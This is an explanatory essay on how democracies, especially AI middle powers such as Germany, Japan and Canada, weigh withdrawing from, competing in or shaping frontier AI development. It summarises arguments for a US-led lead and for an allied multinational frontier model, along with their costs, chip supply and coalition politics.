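# Withdraw, compete or shape: how democracies choose their stance toward frontier AI development

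## What the choice is and which democracies face it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build these models, with Chinese developers close behind. Democracies disagree about how to respond. A government can stay out of building such systems, try to build one, or try to influence how others build theirs. The United States faces a version of this choice too, but its position is very different because most of the companies operate under its laws.

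### What goes into a frontier model

A general-purpose model, unlike software made for one job, can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions in graduate-level chemistry. Developers make such models by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how this works. A model is a network of simple processing nodes arranged in layers, and each connection between two nodes has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights rather than programmed by hand, so anyone with a copy of the weights and machines powerful enough to run them has the model.

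The expensive part of AI is compute, the processing power that developers need to train models and users need to run them. It comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Assembling the compute, data and specialist staff for a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many recent gains have also come from using more compute when a model is run, so that it can work through intermediate steps before it answers. A country that never trains its own model therefore still needs a good supply of chips, or access to someone else's, to get the best out of AI.

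Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough compute can run the resulting open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes deciding such releases case by case, points out that publication lets outsiders reuse, modify and adapt what the model has learned. Open-weight models appeal to governments with no domestic developer because no foreign supplier can switch off a copy running on domestic machines. That lack of control is also dangerous, because developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is out, and users can strip its safeguards more easily than those of a model on the developer's own servers.

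Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence would be one that far exceeds them. How much a country risks by staying out depends heavily on whether and when either arrives, and there is no consensus on that. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, is an attempt to plan under this uncertainty. According to the paper, major American AI companies forecast the greatest transformation of political and economic power in human history, while sceptics doubt both the date and the scale.

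### How few countries build them

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, which the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published shortly before an international AI summit in February 2026. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models between them, while the rest of the world released 13.

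The compute figure fits an independent estimate. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026 and based on customs records, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two countries' combined share is lower in the newer estimate, but the methods differ too much for this to show that other countries are catching up. China's share is the least certain of these figures because smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its compute through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

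Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and their capital spending will probably pass $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. For a democracy outside the United States, who owns the chips can matter as much as where they are, because a data centre in Germany may belong to an American company that is subject to American law.

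Counts of models vary by source and by month. For 2024, the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), credited American institutions with 40 notable models, Chinese ones with 15 and all of Europe with three, well below ECFR's totals for the same year. Stanford HAI uses a database that Epoch AI curates by hand and keeps updating with models from earlier years, which may explain part of the difference. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the United States 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. South Korea's science ministry has since reported higher numbers for 2025, which Brookings cites: 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean. The combined share of the United States and China varies less than the totals, at 85% on ECFR's count for 2024 and about 90%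 on Stanford HAI's for 2025.

Even these lists make the countries at the bottom look stronger than they are. Epoch AI counts a model as "notable" if it achieves a state-of-the-art result, is historically significant or is heavily cited, so a notable model can fall well short of the frontier. Brookings admires what South Korea has done with its resources but acknowledges that Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones.

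In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), even though China has a small fraction of America's chips. This offers would-be builders elsewhere only a little encouragement, because China still has far more compute than any of them.

### Withdrawal, competition and shaping

Withdrawal means deciding not to build frontier AI. One government may withdraw because it thinks the money is better spent elsewhere. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a Wired-Gov press release from February 2026, makes this case for Britain and Canada, arguing that they lack the scale to keep pace in building AGI and should concentrate on getting narrower applications into farms, shipyards and hospitals. Another government may withdraw because it thinks building more powerful general AI is wrong, whoever does it.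 The first government would then seek good terms on American or Chinese models, while the second would have reason to discourage everyone, including its own suppliers, from building more powerful models.

Competition means trying to build frontier AI, which for most democracies means working with others. Some would join a bloc led by the United States. The closest thing to this today is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but they are not building a model together. Others want a coalition without the United States. ECFR proposes a "club" of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea that would share the cost of research and give members access to one another's computing centres.

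A country that joins Pax Silica may not be free to join other coalitions. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but, as Brookings observes, the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a purely democratic coalition. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

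Shaping means trying to change how others build and release frontier AI, through law, testing, diplomacy or bargaining. Bargaining depends on having something the builders need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Analysts call a step in the supply chain a chokepoint when few firms or countries control it and others cannot quickly replace them. Both of these chokepoints are outside the United States and China, although American law already applies to some chip-making equipment that foreign firms produce with American technology.

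In practice, governments mix withdrawal, competition and shaping. Japan belongs to Pax Silica, buys American chips and cloud services, and backs a domestic consortium, Noetra, that is developing models for robots and factories. Chatham House therefore sorts the options differently, into specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with similar states, and hedging among several suppliers. These are ways for a country to gain some control over the AI it uses. Many governments now call this sovereign AI, meaning capacity that a state can use and direct without another state's permission. Withdrawal, competition and shaping concern the narrower question of what a government does about the making of frontier models. On that question, Chatham House states that the EU will not become a frontier leader, while ECFR wants the EU to lead other countries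 towards the frontier.

### Two kinds of chooser

The democracies facing this choice differ in how much power they have over leading AI developers. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most of the others. Its government could license them, tax them or order them to stop. In June 2026, for example, its directive on foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Germany and Japan host no such companies.

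Researchers call countries in the German or Japanese position AI middle powers, though some prefer "bridge powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as one that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy the models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Such a state has to govern products from companies "it cannot license or tax". Schwab and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below that threshold. Britain is an awkward case for another reason, because the laboratory DeepMind developed there but Google bought it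 in 2014. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss.

The same word therefore names different acts in Washington and in Berlin or Tokyo.

| Stance | For the United States | For an AI middle power |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Halting or slowing developers under its own law, which changes the frontier itself | Declining to fund a developer, while frontier work continues elsewhere |
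| Competition | Keeping a lead that its companies already hold | Building from far behind, or contributing to an American-led effort |
| Shaping | Writing rules for companies at home and controlling exports of chips and models | Setting conditions on sale, testing models, negotiating, or using a chokepoint |

Arguments about "democracies" in general go wrong when they apply a point about one column to the other. For example, the objection that restraint would hand the lead to China has force against an American halt but very little against a German decision not to start, because Germany has no lead to hand over. A middle power that gives up on building faces a different risk. It loses little influence over the frontier, because it had little, but it may become more dependent on those who keep building.

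The European Union has some power over foreign developers because its AI Act places duties on those who want to sell there. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the EU can act only on the sale of a model in Europe, and cannot stop a company in California from training one.

Security, economic and ethical reasons recur on every side of the debate. Security reasons concern safety from attack and coercion. For example, a government may want its own frontier model so that no foreign government can cut off the tools that defend its networks. Economic reasons concern money and work, as when a finance ministry asks whether a few billion euros would raise productivity more by training a model or by helping firms use existing ones. Ethical reasons concern what is right to build and who should decide, such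 as whether a few companies may create systems whose dangers fall on people around the world who had no say. The same kind of reason can support opposite stances. Security can be a reason to build a model, if a government fears being cut off, or to refuse to build one, if it fears that nobody will be able to control the result.

The balance among these concerns has shifted since November 2023, when Britain convened the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier models. Dependence was already a worry. Three months earlier, *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023) had revisited a 2018 prediction that some countries would have no choice but to become vassal states of the United States or China. It described governments subsidising national champions and considering models of their own, including a British one that the press called "BritGPT". Britain's prime minister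 had by then cooled on that project, and his government hoped to make the country a hub for AI safety instead. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together against coercion by the great powers. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi the next month, was the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). An industry newsletter, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), described it as a decisive turn from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The summit's declaration, signed by 86 countries including the United States and China, still called for secure and trustworthy AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives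 such as one to pool research capacity across borders.

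## The case for a democratic lead under the United States

The New Delhi declaration bound nobody. Some writers think that no agreement on frontier AI will hold until one side is clearly ahead, and they want that side to be the United States, with its allies behind it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI will give those who control it great military and economic power.
2. Someone will build it, whatever any one country decides.
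3. Authoritarian states would use it to repress their own people and coerce other countries.
4. Democracies should therefore build it first and use their lead to set terms for everyone else.

Most of the people who make this argument sell the technology or invest in it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI has published its own version of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Their financial interest does not refute the argument, but curbs on Chinese developers and a push for American AI exports would be good for their businesses as well as, if they are right, for democracy.

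### From the "entente" to 2028

Aschenbrenner (2024) made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and complained that American laboratories treated security as an afterthought. Later that year, Amodei named the strategy the "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used the same name, while others privately preferred "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark thinks the strategy is against America's security interests.

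In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this did not mean limits on chip sales had failed, although some people had concluded that it did. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", with two countries holding such systems. Otherwise it would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI.

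These arguments relied on forecasts, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, could also point to an existing product. In April, the company had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use it, and could have used it against American infrastructure.

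### Why its holders think the lead matters so much

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give military advantages well beyond hacking. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition's equipment was some 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for example by locating submarines that are now too quiet to find.

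The comparison leaves out the step of turning a better model into weapons. The coalition already had its weapons in the field and crews trained to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that billions of automated scientists would compress decades of weapons research into years, and that robot factories would build the results. He concedes that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down. The evidence from Mythos Preview supports the claim that a leading model brings an advantage in cyber operations, but it is much weaker support for the claim that such a model brings complete military dominance.

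The case for a democratic lead assumes that someone will build such systems. Amodei expects this for commercial reasons. Smarter models are worth so much that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on a smarter model. Aschenbrenner adds that a treaty to stop would be unstable. Cold War arms control left each side thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little, but a few months' head start on superintelligence might be decisive, and each government would fear that the other was cheating. His argument depends heavily on how well governments could detect a secret project. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful about detection, since frontier training needs enormous, visible facilities and chips from very few suppliers. He warns that his proposals would be much less useful if developers learned to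 do without these facilities and chips.

Dictators have always needed police officers, soldiers and informers, some of whom refuse orders or change sides. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on its publication in January, Amodei argues that powerful AI would remove this limit on repression. One system could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, and armed drones could follow them. Anthropic's main evidence that the Chinese government would want such tools is its use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner is most concerned that a dictator with obedient machines could permanently prevent societies from discovering and correcting their mistakes. He says that he does not know what the right values are, and so wants to preserve societies that can do this.

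A lead would give the United States time and bargaining power. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safe, which a country two months ahead could not do. (Whether trying to get that far ahead makes disaster more likely is a separate dispute, and Amodei himself has since called for a slower pace.) Aschenbrenner expects that once China knew it could not win, it would accept a deal in which the United States promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Anthropic also favours talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they will go best from a position of strength.

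A government facing permanent inferiority might not respond by negotiating. Aschenbrenner himself warns that rivals would have strong incentives to strike first, before the leader pulled away. His deal therefore has to come after China knows it has lost but before it tries to stop the United States by force.

### How the United States would keep ahead

The plan starts with limiting China's access to chips. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making machines or models to foreigners, or giving foreigners access to them, and American controls already bar China from buying the best AI chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing performance as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that this shortage also holds back Chinese research, because developers find better training methods by running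 experiments, which need chips.

Despite the controls, Chinese companies still get access to American chips. Amodei reasoned in 2025 that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that this was not an isolated case. Chinese companies can also use American chips legally, because the law covers the sale of a chip but not remote use of it. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* found that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap in the law, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Anthropic wants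 Congress to close that gap, along with others in the controls on chip-making machines and their maintenance.

The next step is to stop rivals from copying American models. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one and so gains some of the better model's abilities without repeating the research. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It asks Congress to state clearly that the practice is illegal and to let American developers share information about it. Anthropic has a direct interest in these measures, because its own models are among those it wants to protect.

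Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without having to reproduce it. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and use them to overtake the United States. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a state. Export controls would limit the damage from a theft, because the thief would still need chips to run the model. They would not prevent it, because running one copy takes far less compute than developing the model did.

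Finally, the United States would spread its chips and models among friendly countries. Anthropic fears that Huawei and Alibaba will otherwise fill poorer markets with cheap, good-enough data centres, giving Beijing influence over the countries that use them. Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy calls for a coalition whose members share critical supplies and tighten chip controls together, according to a summary from Fudan University. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes members walling themselves off from autocracies.

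Amodei does not accept that spreading American technology is a reason to sell it to China. He has compared such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. A US-led arrangement would give allies better AI but make them more dependent on Washington.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

*2028* describes two scenarios. In the favourable one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. When an American developer releases a model with a major new ability that year, China has no equivalent until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because its companies, government and army adopt them faster.

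Anthropic puts the present lead at "at least several months" and calls that estimate uncertain. The favourable scenario therefore needs the lead to grow several times over in about two years. It requires the United States to enforce tighter chip controls and disrupt distillation, and China's chipmakers to stay years behind. Anthropic gives no calculation showing that these conditions would produce a lead of 12 months rather than six. It says that success "may" be possible, a qualification that is easy to miss because the rest of the paper is so confident in tone.

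Supporters of a US lead also disagree somewhat about which input matters most. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could make adequate AI chips with older equipment, and that electricity would be the tighter limit on the largest data centres. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If he was right, chip controls alone cannot guarantee a long lead. Huawei's production figures support Anthropic's view for now, but they describe a shortage in 2026 and 2027, and the scenario depends on the shortage lasting through 2028 and beyond.

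Better models would not be enough either. Anthropic describes a contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and the political stability of the countries using them. It considers intelligence the most important, but accepts that China could offset a weaker model by using it more widely, in which case a lead on benchmarks would matter much less in practice.

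### Rules for the leader

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) treats compute leadership as one part of a plan for American law. OpenAI wants stronger export controls and more investment in data centres and energy, and calls leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy". Most of the document concerns how the federal government should supervise companies such as OpenAI. It proposes a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois. The law would require published safety plans, annual independent audits, and protection for model weights and whistleblowers, and would penalise companies that don't comply. It would also override state laws on the same risks.

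Under this plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but not stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Each company would still decide when to release its own models, although OpenAI says no single company should decide the pace of AI development.

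In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving the government the power to stop or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Even *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), which criticizes Amodei's foreign policy, calls this an important argument. The power to stop a release matters for the claim that democracies would use their lead well, because it would let an elected government refuse a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let it publish a warning.

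### A joint project with allies

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every leading developer is American, and allies are suppliers and customers. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, instead proposes a US-led public-private partnership in which the American government, allied democracies and leading companies would together pay for giant computing centres and train frontier models. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, an American-led weapon that allies helped to pay for, with access that depended on their contribution. He prefers this comparison to the common label "CERN for AI" because CERN, the European physics laboratory, does science with few military uses and can welcome rivals. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

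Belfield ranks this partnership on seven properties against a project run by private companies and one run by a single government. In the table, 1 is the best.

| Property | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
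| Safe | Nobody deploys the system before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It does not set off a race that rewards shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It is unlikely to provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to turn it against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one author's judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate. His reasoning is most persuasive on surprise attacks. A president could order one in secret, but would struggle to bring several governments and companies into the plan without a rival finding out.

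The partnership would grow in five phases. Members would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, then train a model and, if it succeeded, pay for larger ones. Later the partnership would get priority access to the best chips, which would draw the remaining private and national projects into it. In the last phase it would become a place where rivals such as China could verify agreements without joining. Belfield acknowledges that this would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, which would be more bureaucratic and need strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

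Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, with the computing centres on American soil and guarded by American agencies. Allies could object or leave. But a government that left would not get back a data centre it had already paid for in Texas, so the threat to leave would weaken as the project grew. The top marks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse therefore seem generous.

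The financial case has also weakened since 2024. Belfield thought clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would force companies to risk everything, which gave allied governments a reason to offer funding. American technology companies are now spending on that scale themselves, so Washington needs allied money less. It still needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, and supplying those would give allies a better claim to a say.

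### When the danger is at home

If powerful AI lets a ruler do without obedient soldiers and officials, it does so in a democracy too, as supporters of the lead know. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that most worry Amodei, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic states that host large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei runs an AI company himself and calls this last ranking "somewhat awkward". Democracies normally have safeguards against a government that turns its army or intelligence services on its own people. AI could bypass these safeguards because it needs so few people to operate, and Amodei adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

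A critic in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects that he explains how terrible this power would be and then works to hand it to the American military, under a president who has just invaded another country. In the critic's view, "democracies" is too reassuring a word for the particular government that would hold the lead.

Amodei replies that democracies must have the technology, because nothing else could match an autocracy that had it, but that law must limit how they use it. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds autonomous weapons and AI military strategists harder to judge, since Ukraine or Taiwan might need them to survive. He fears most that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should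 block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was proposing a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wants public scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government.

This is a serious reply, but it means that being a democracy is no longer enough to make a country a safe leader. The country must also pass and enforce new limits on its own government, which would have to accept them just as it gained the means to ignore them. Amodei's plan requires those limits to be in place before the government has that power, yet he complains that Congress can take several years to act and that AI transforms itself in the same time.

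## The case for a frontier model built by allied democracies

German and Canadian voters have no say in whether Congress passes the limits that Amodei wants. If an American government misused its lead or stopped sharing it, those voters would have to live with the result. Some analysts therefore argue that democracies other than the United States should jointly build and own a frontier model.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is sceptical of an allied frontier model, but *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) is one of the most detailed plans for building one. He would prefer allies to supply American developers with data centres and industrial expertise in return for access to their models. He accepts the logic of the argument for an allied model and disputes only its premises. He expects some readers to treat his essay as a plan and others to treat it as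 proof that the plan is hopeless.

### Why renting or copying would not be enough

The argument depends on the assumptions that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies cannot count on the United States to share those systems. If both hold, a country without a frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one.

Leicht wrote just after the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model. In his view, the American government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without anyone seriously considering the effect on allies. He argues that trade and investment ties cannot restrain a president who acts on short-term domestic concerns while Congress does nothing.

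He is less sure how much a short lead matters. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that discovering a new material a few months early means little if the product takes two years to reach the market. The lead would matter more as AI sped up manufacturing. A company with a better model could design a better product, test it, feed the results back into the model and start the next round before its rivals. He accepts that Europeans might do quite well at first, buying better and cheaper American goods, but he worries more that they would gradually lose the power to refuse American demands.

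A cheaper strategy would be to stay a few months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks this would either cost too much or stop working. A developer that did all its own research would spend nearly as much as the leaders on a worse product. One that learned from the leaders' models would depend on access to them, which Washington could restrict. And if a lead of a few months is decisive, a follower would be too far behind anyway.

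*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The paper comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It argues that countries without frontier models must choose between "dependency", if they adopt foreign systems, and "weakness", if they hold back. Open-weight models help, but some licences forbid military use, and security agencies may stop developers from publishing the most capable models.

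Some European companies agree. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, and the head of the translation company DeepL also wants European models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Both companies would probably benefit from public money for such models.

Even if both assumptions are true, joint ownership protects a country less than the argument implies. Australia would own a share of a model that might run in Canada or France, under rules it could not set alone. It would still be dependent, but on several friendly governments instead of Washington. That may well be better, since no single member could cut off the rest on a whim.

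### Who would join, and what would keep them in

Leicht thinks no single government could afford the project or withstand American pressure alone. He would build the coalition around the European Union, Canada and Australia. Europe has the largest economy and tax base of the three but no frontier laboratory. Canada has skilled researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have the engineers and chip suppliers that the core members lack. He doubts they would join, because they still get on fairly well with Washington and rely on it for security.

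The United States could also buy members off one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, which a British government would find hard to refuse. He proposes making commitments irrevocable by having members pay in all their money on the first day, with no way to get it back.

Paying in advance would protect the project's budget better than its membership. Leicht's plan also depends on governments being willing to withhold lithography machines or memory chips from the United States, and they cannot guarantee that in advance. If the Dutch government changed its mind in the second year, the project would keep the Dutch money but lose much of its bargaining power.

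Abecassis and colleagues want a looser partnership. Members could contribute money, compute, data or people, and their rights to use the resulting models could depend on how much they gave. ECFR proposes an even looser "club", in which other members would pay a fee to use the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. ECFR would leave common regulation until later, because most of the proposed members care more about innovation.

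| | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues | ECFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | "Bridge powers", some as founders and others as research partners | EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
| Commitment | All money on day one, with no refunds | Contributions of different kinds and sizes | Joint research and paid access to one another's computing centres |
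| Method | Copy the leading American laboratories | Share the costliest stage of training and try new methods | Look for new methods, for example in robotics |

A loose club is much easier to start. Canada has already joined EuroHPC, through which European governments buy supercomputers together, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. But members could also leave easily, and they would have little reason to stay once the US government made them a better offer.

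### Copy the leaders or try something else

Leicht would give the money to a new organisation that worked like an American AI company. It would hire engineers from existing laboratories on very high salaries, give them enormous amounts of compute and otherwise leave them alone. Each member government would appoint one representative to pass messages between the politicians and the engineers. He insists on copying the American companies because only one way of building a frontier model is known to work. He dismisses the EU's preference for long-term research, arguing that its results would arrive after American superintelligence.

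Abecassis and colleagues start from the cost of training a model, which is the same whether the model serves one country or ten. Members could therefore share the cost of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data, and then separately adapt the model to their own languages and industries. They could also jointly pay for expert-labelled data, which is expensive and which companies usually keep private. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

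The partnership would also try methods that the largest companies have neglected. Abecassis and colleagues think that better reasoning may require new algorithms, and that banks or hospitals would pay for more reliable models. As evidence that performance doesn't depend only on money, they cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

However, being fairly close to the frontier is not enough if a few months' lead is decisive. A better algorithm also might not save much compute, since ECFR itself expects new approaches to improve with scale, as present ones do. Unless the partnership keeps a successful method secret, American companies could adopt it and run it on far more chips. New methods look most useful as insurance in case present methods stop improving, and much less useful to a country that expects present methods to lead to superintelligence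 within a few years.

### $125 billion a year

Leicht estimates, based on what he calls educated guesses, that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is about 17% of the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned for 2026, as reported after their first-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The comparison somewhat understates the project's relative spending on AI, because those companies also build data centres for online shopping, advertising and cloud customers.

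Meta makes a better comparison because it is one company trying to catch up. It planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, more than the coalition would spend in a year. Yet Leicht does not count it among the leaders and describes its superintelligence laboratory as absorbed in internal drama. OpenAI's data-centre programme, Stargate, is projected to receive over $500 billion in investment over four years, according to the think tank CEPA. The coalition's budget would be roughly the same size as Stargate's, but would also have to cover salaries and research.

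Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. By these projections, a coalition that each year from 2025 to 2028 built one such cluster and completed one such run would spend about $51 billion in total, a tenth of Leicht's estimate.

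Much of the gap arises because the lower estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and the several large projects that a leading laboratory may run in a year. It also assumes that past trends will continue, though costs may rise faster. Abecassis and colleagues projected about $1.15 billion for a training run, but they note that Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The lower figures may show that a coalition could afford to train one impressive model. Leicht's estimate is closer to the cost of staying at the frontier, which the argument for ownership requires.

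The coalition could afford $500 billion if everyone on Leicht's list joined. The core alone would find it much harder, because without Britain, Japan and South Korea the EU would have to pay most of it. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has named a similar sum, €500 billion, for European AI as a whole, including European models, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

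### Chips and electricity

Leicht's rough guess is that the project would need three million chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the clusters that Epoch AI had catalogued in the G7 countries outside the United States had the computing power of only 79,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in October 2025. Brookings reports that Japan's Noetra consortium plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's estimate.

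Even with American permission, the coalition would have to outbid American companies that already cannot get enough AI chips, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the American government might not, especially if the customer intended to build a model that Washington could not switch off. The government could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence or support for Ukraine.

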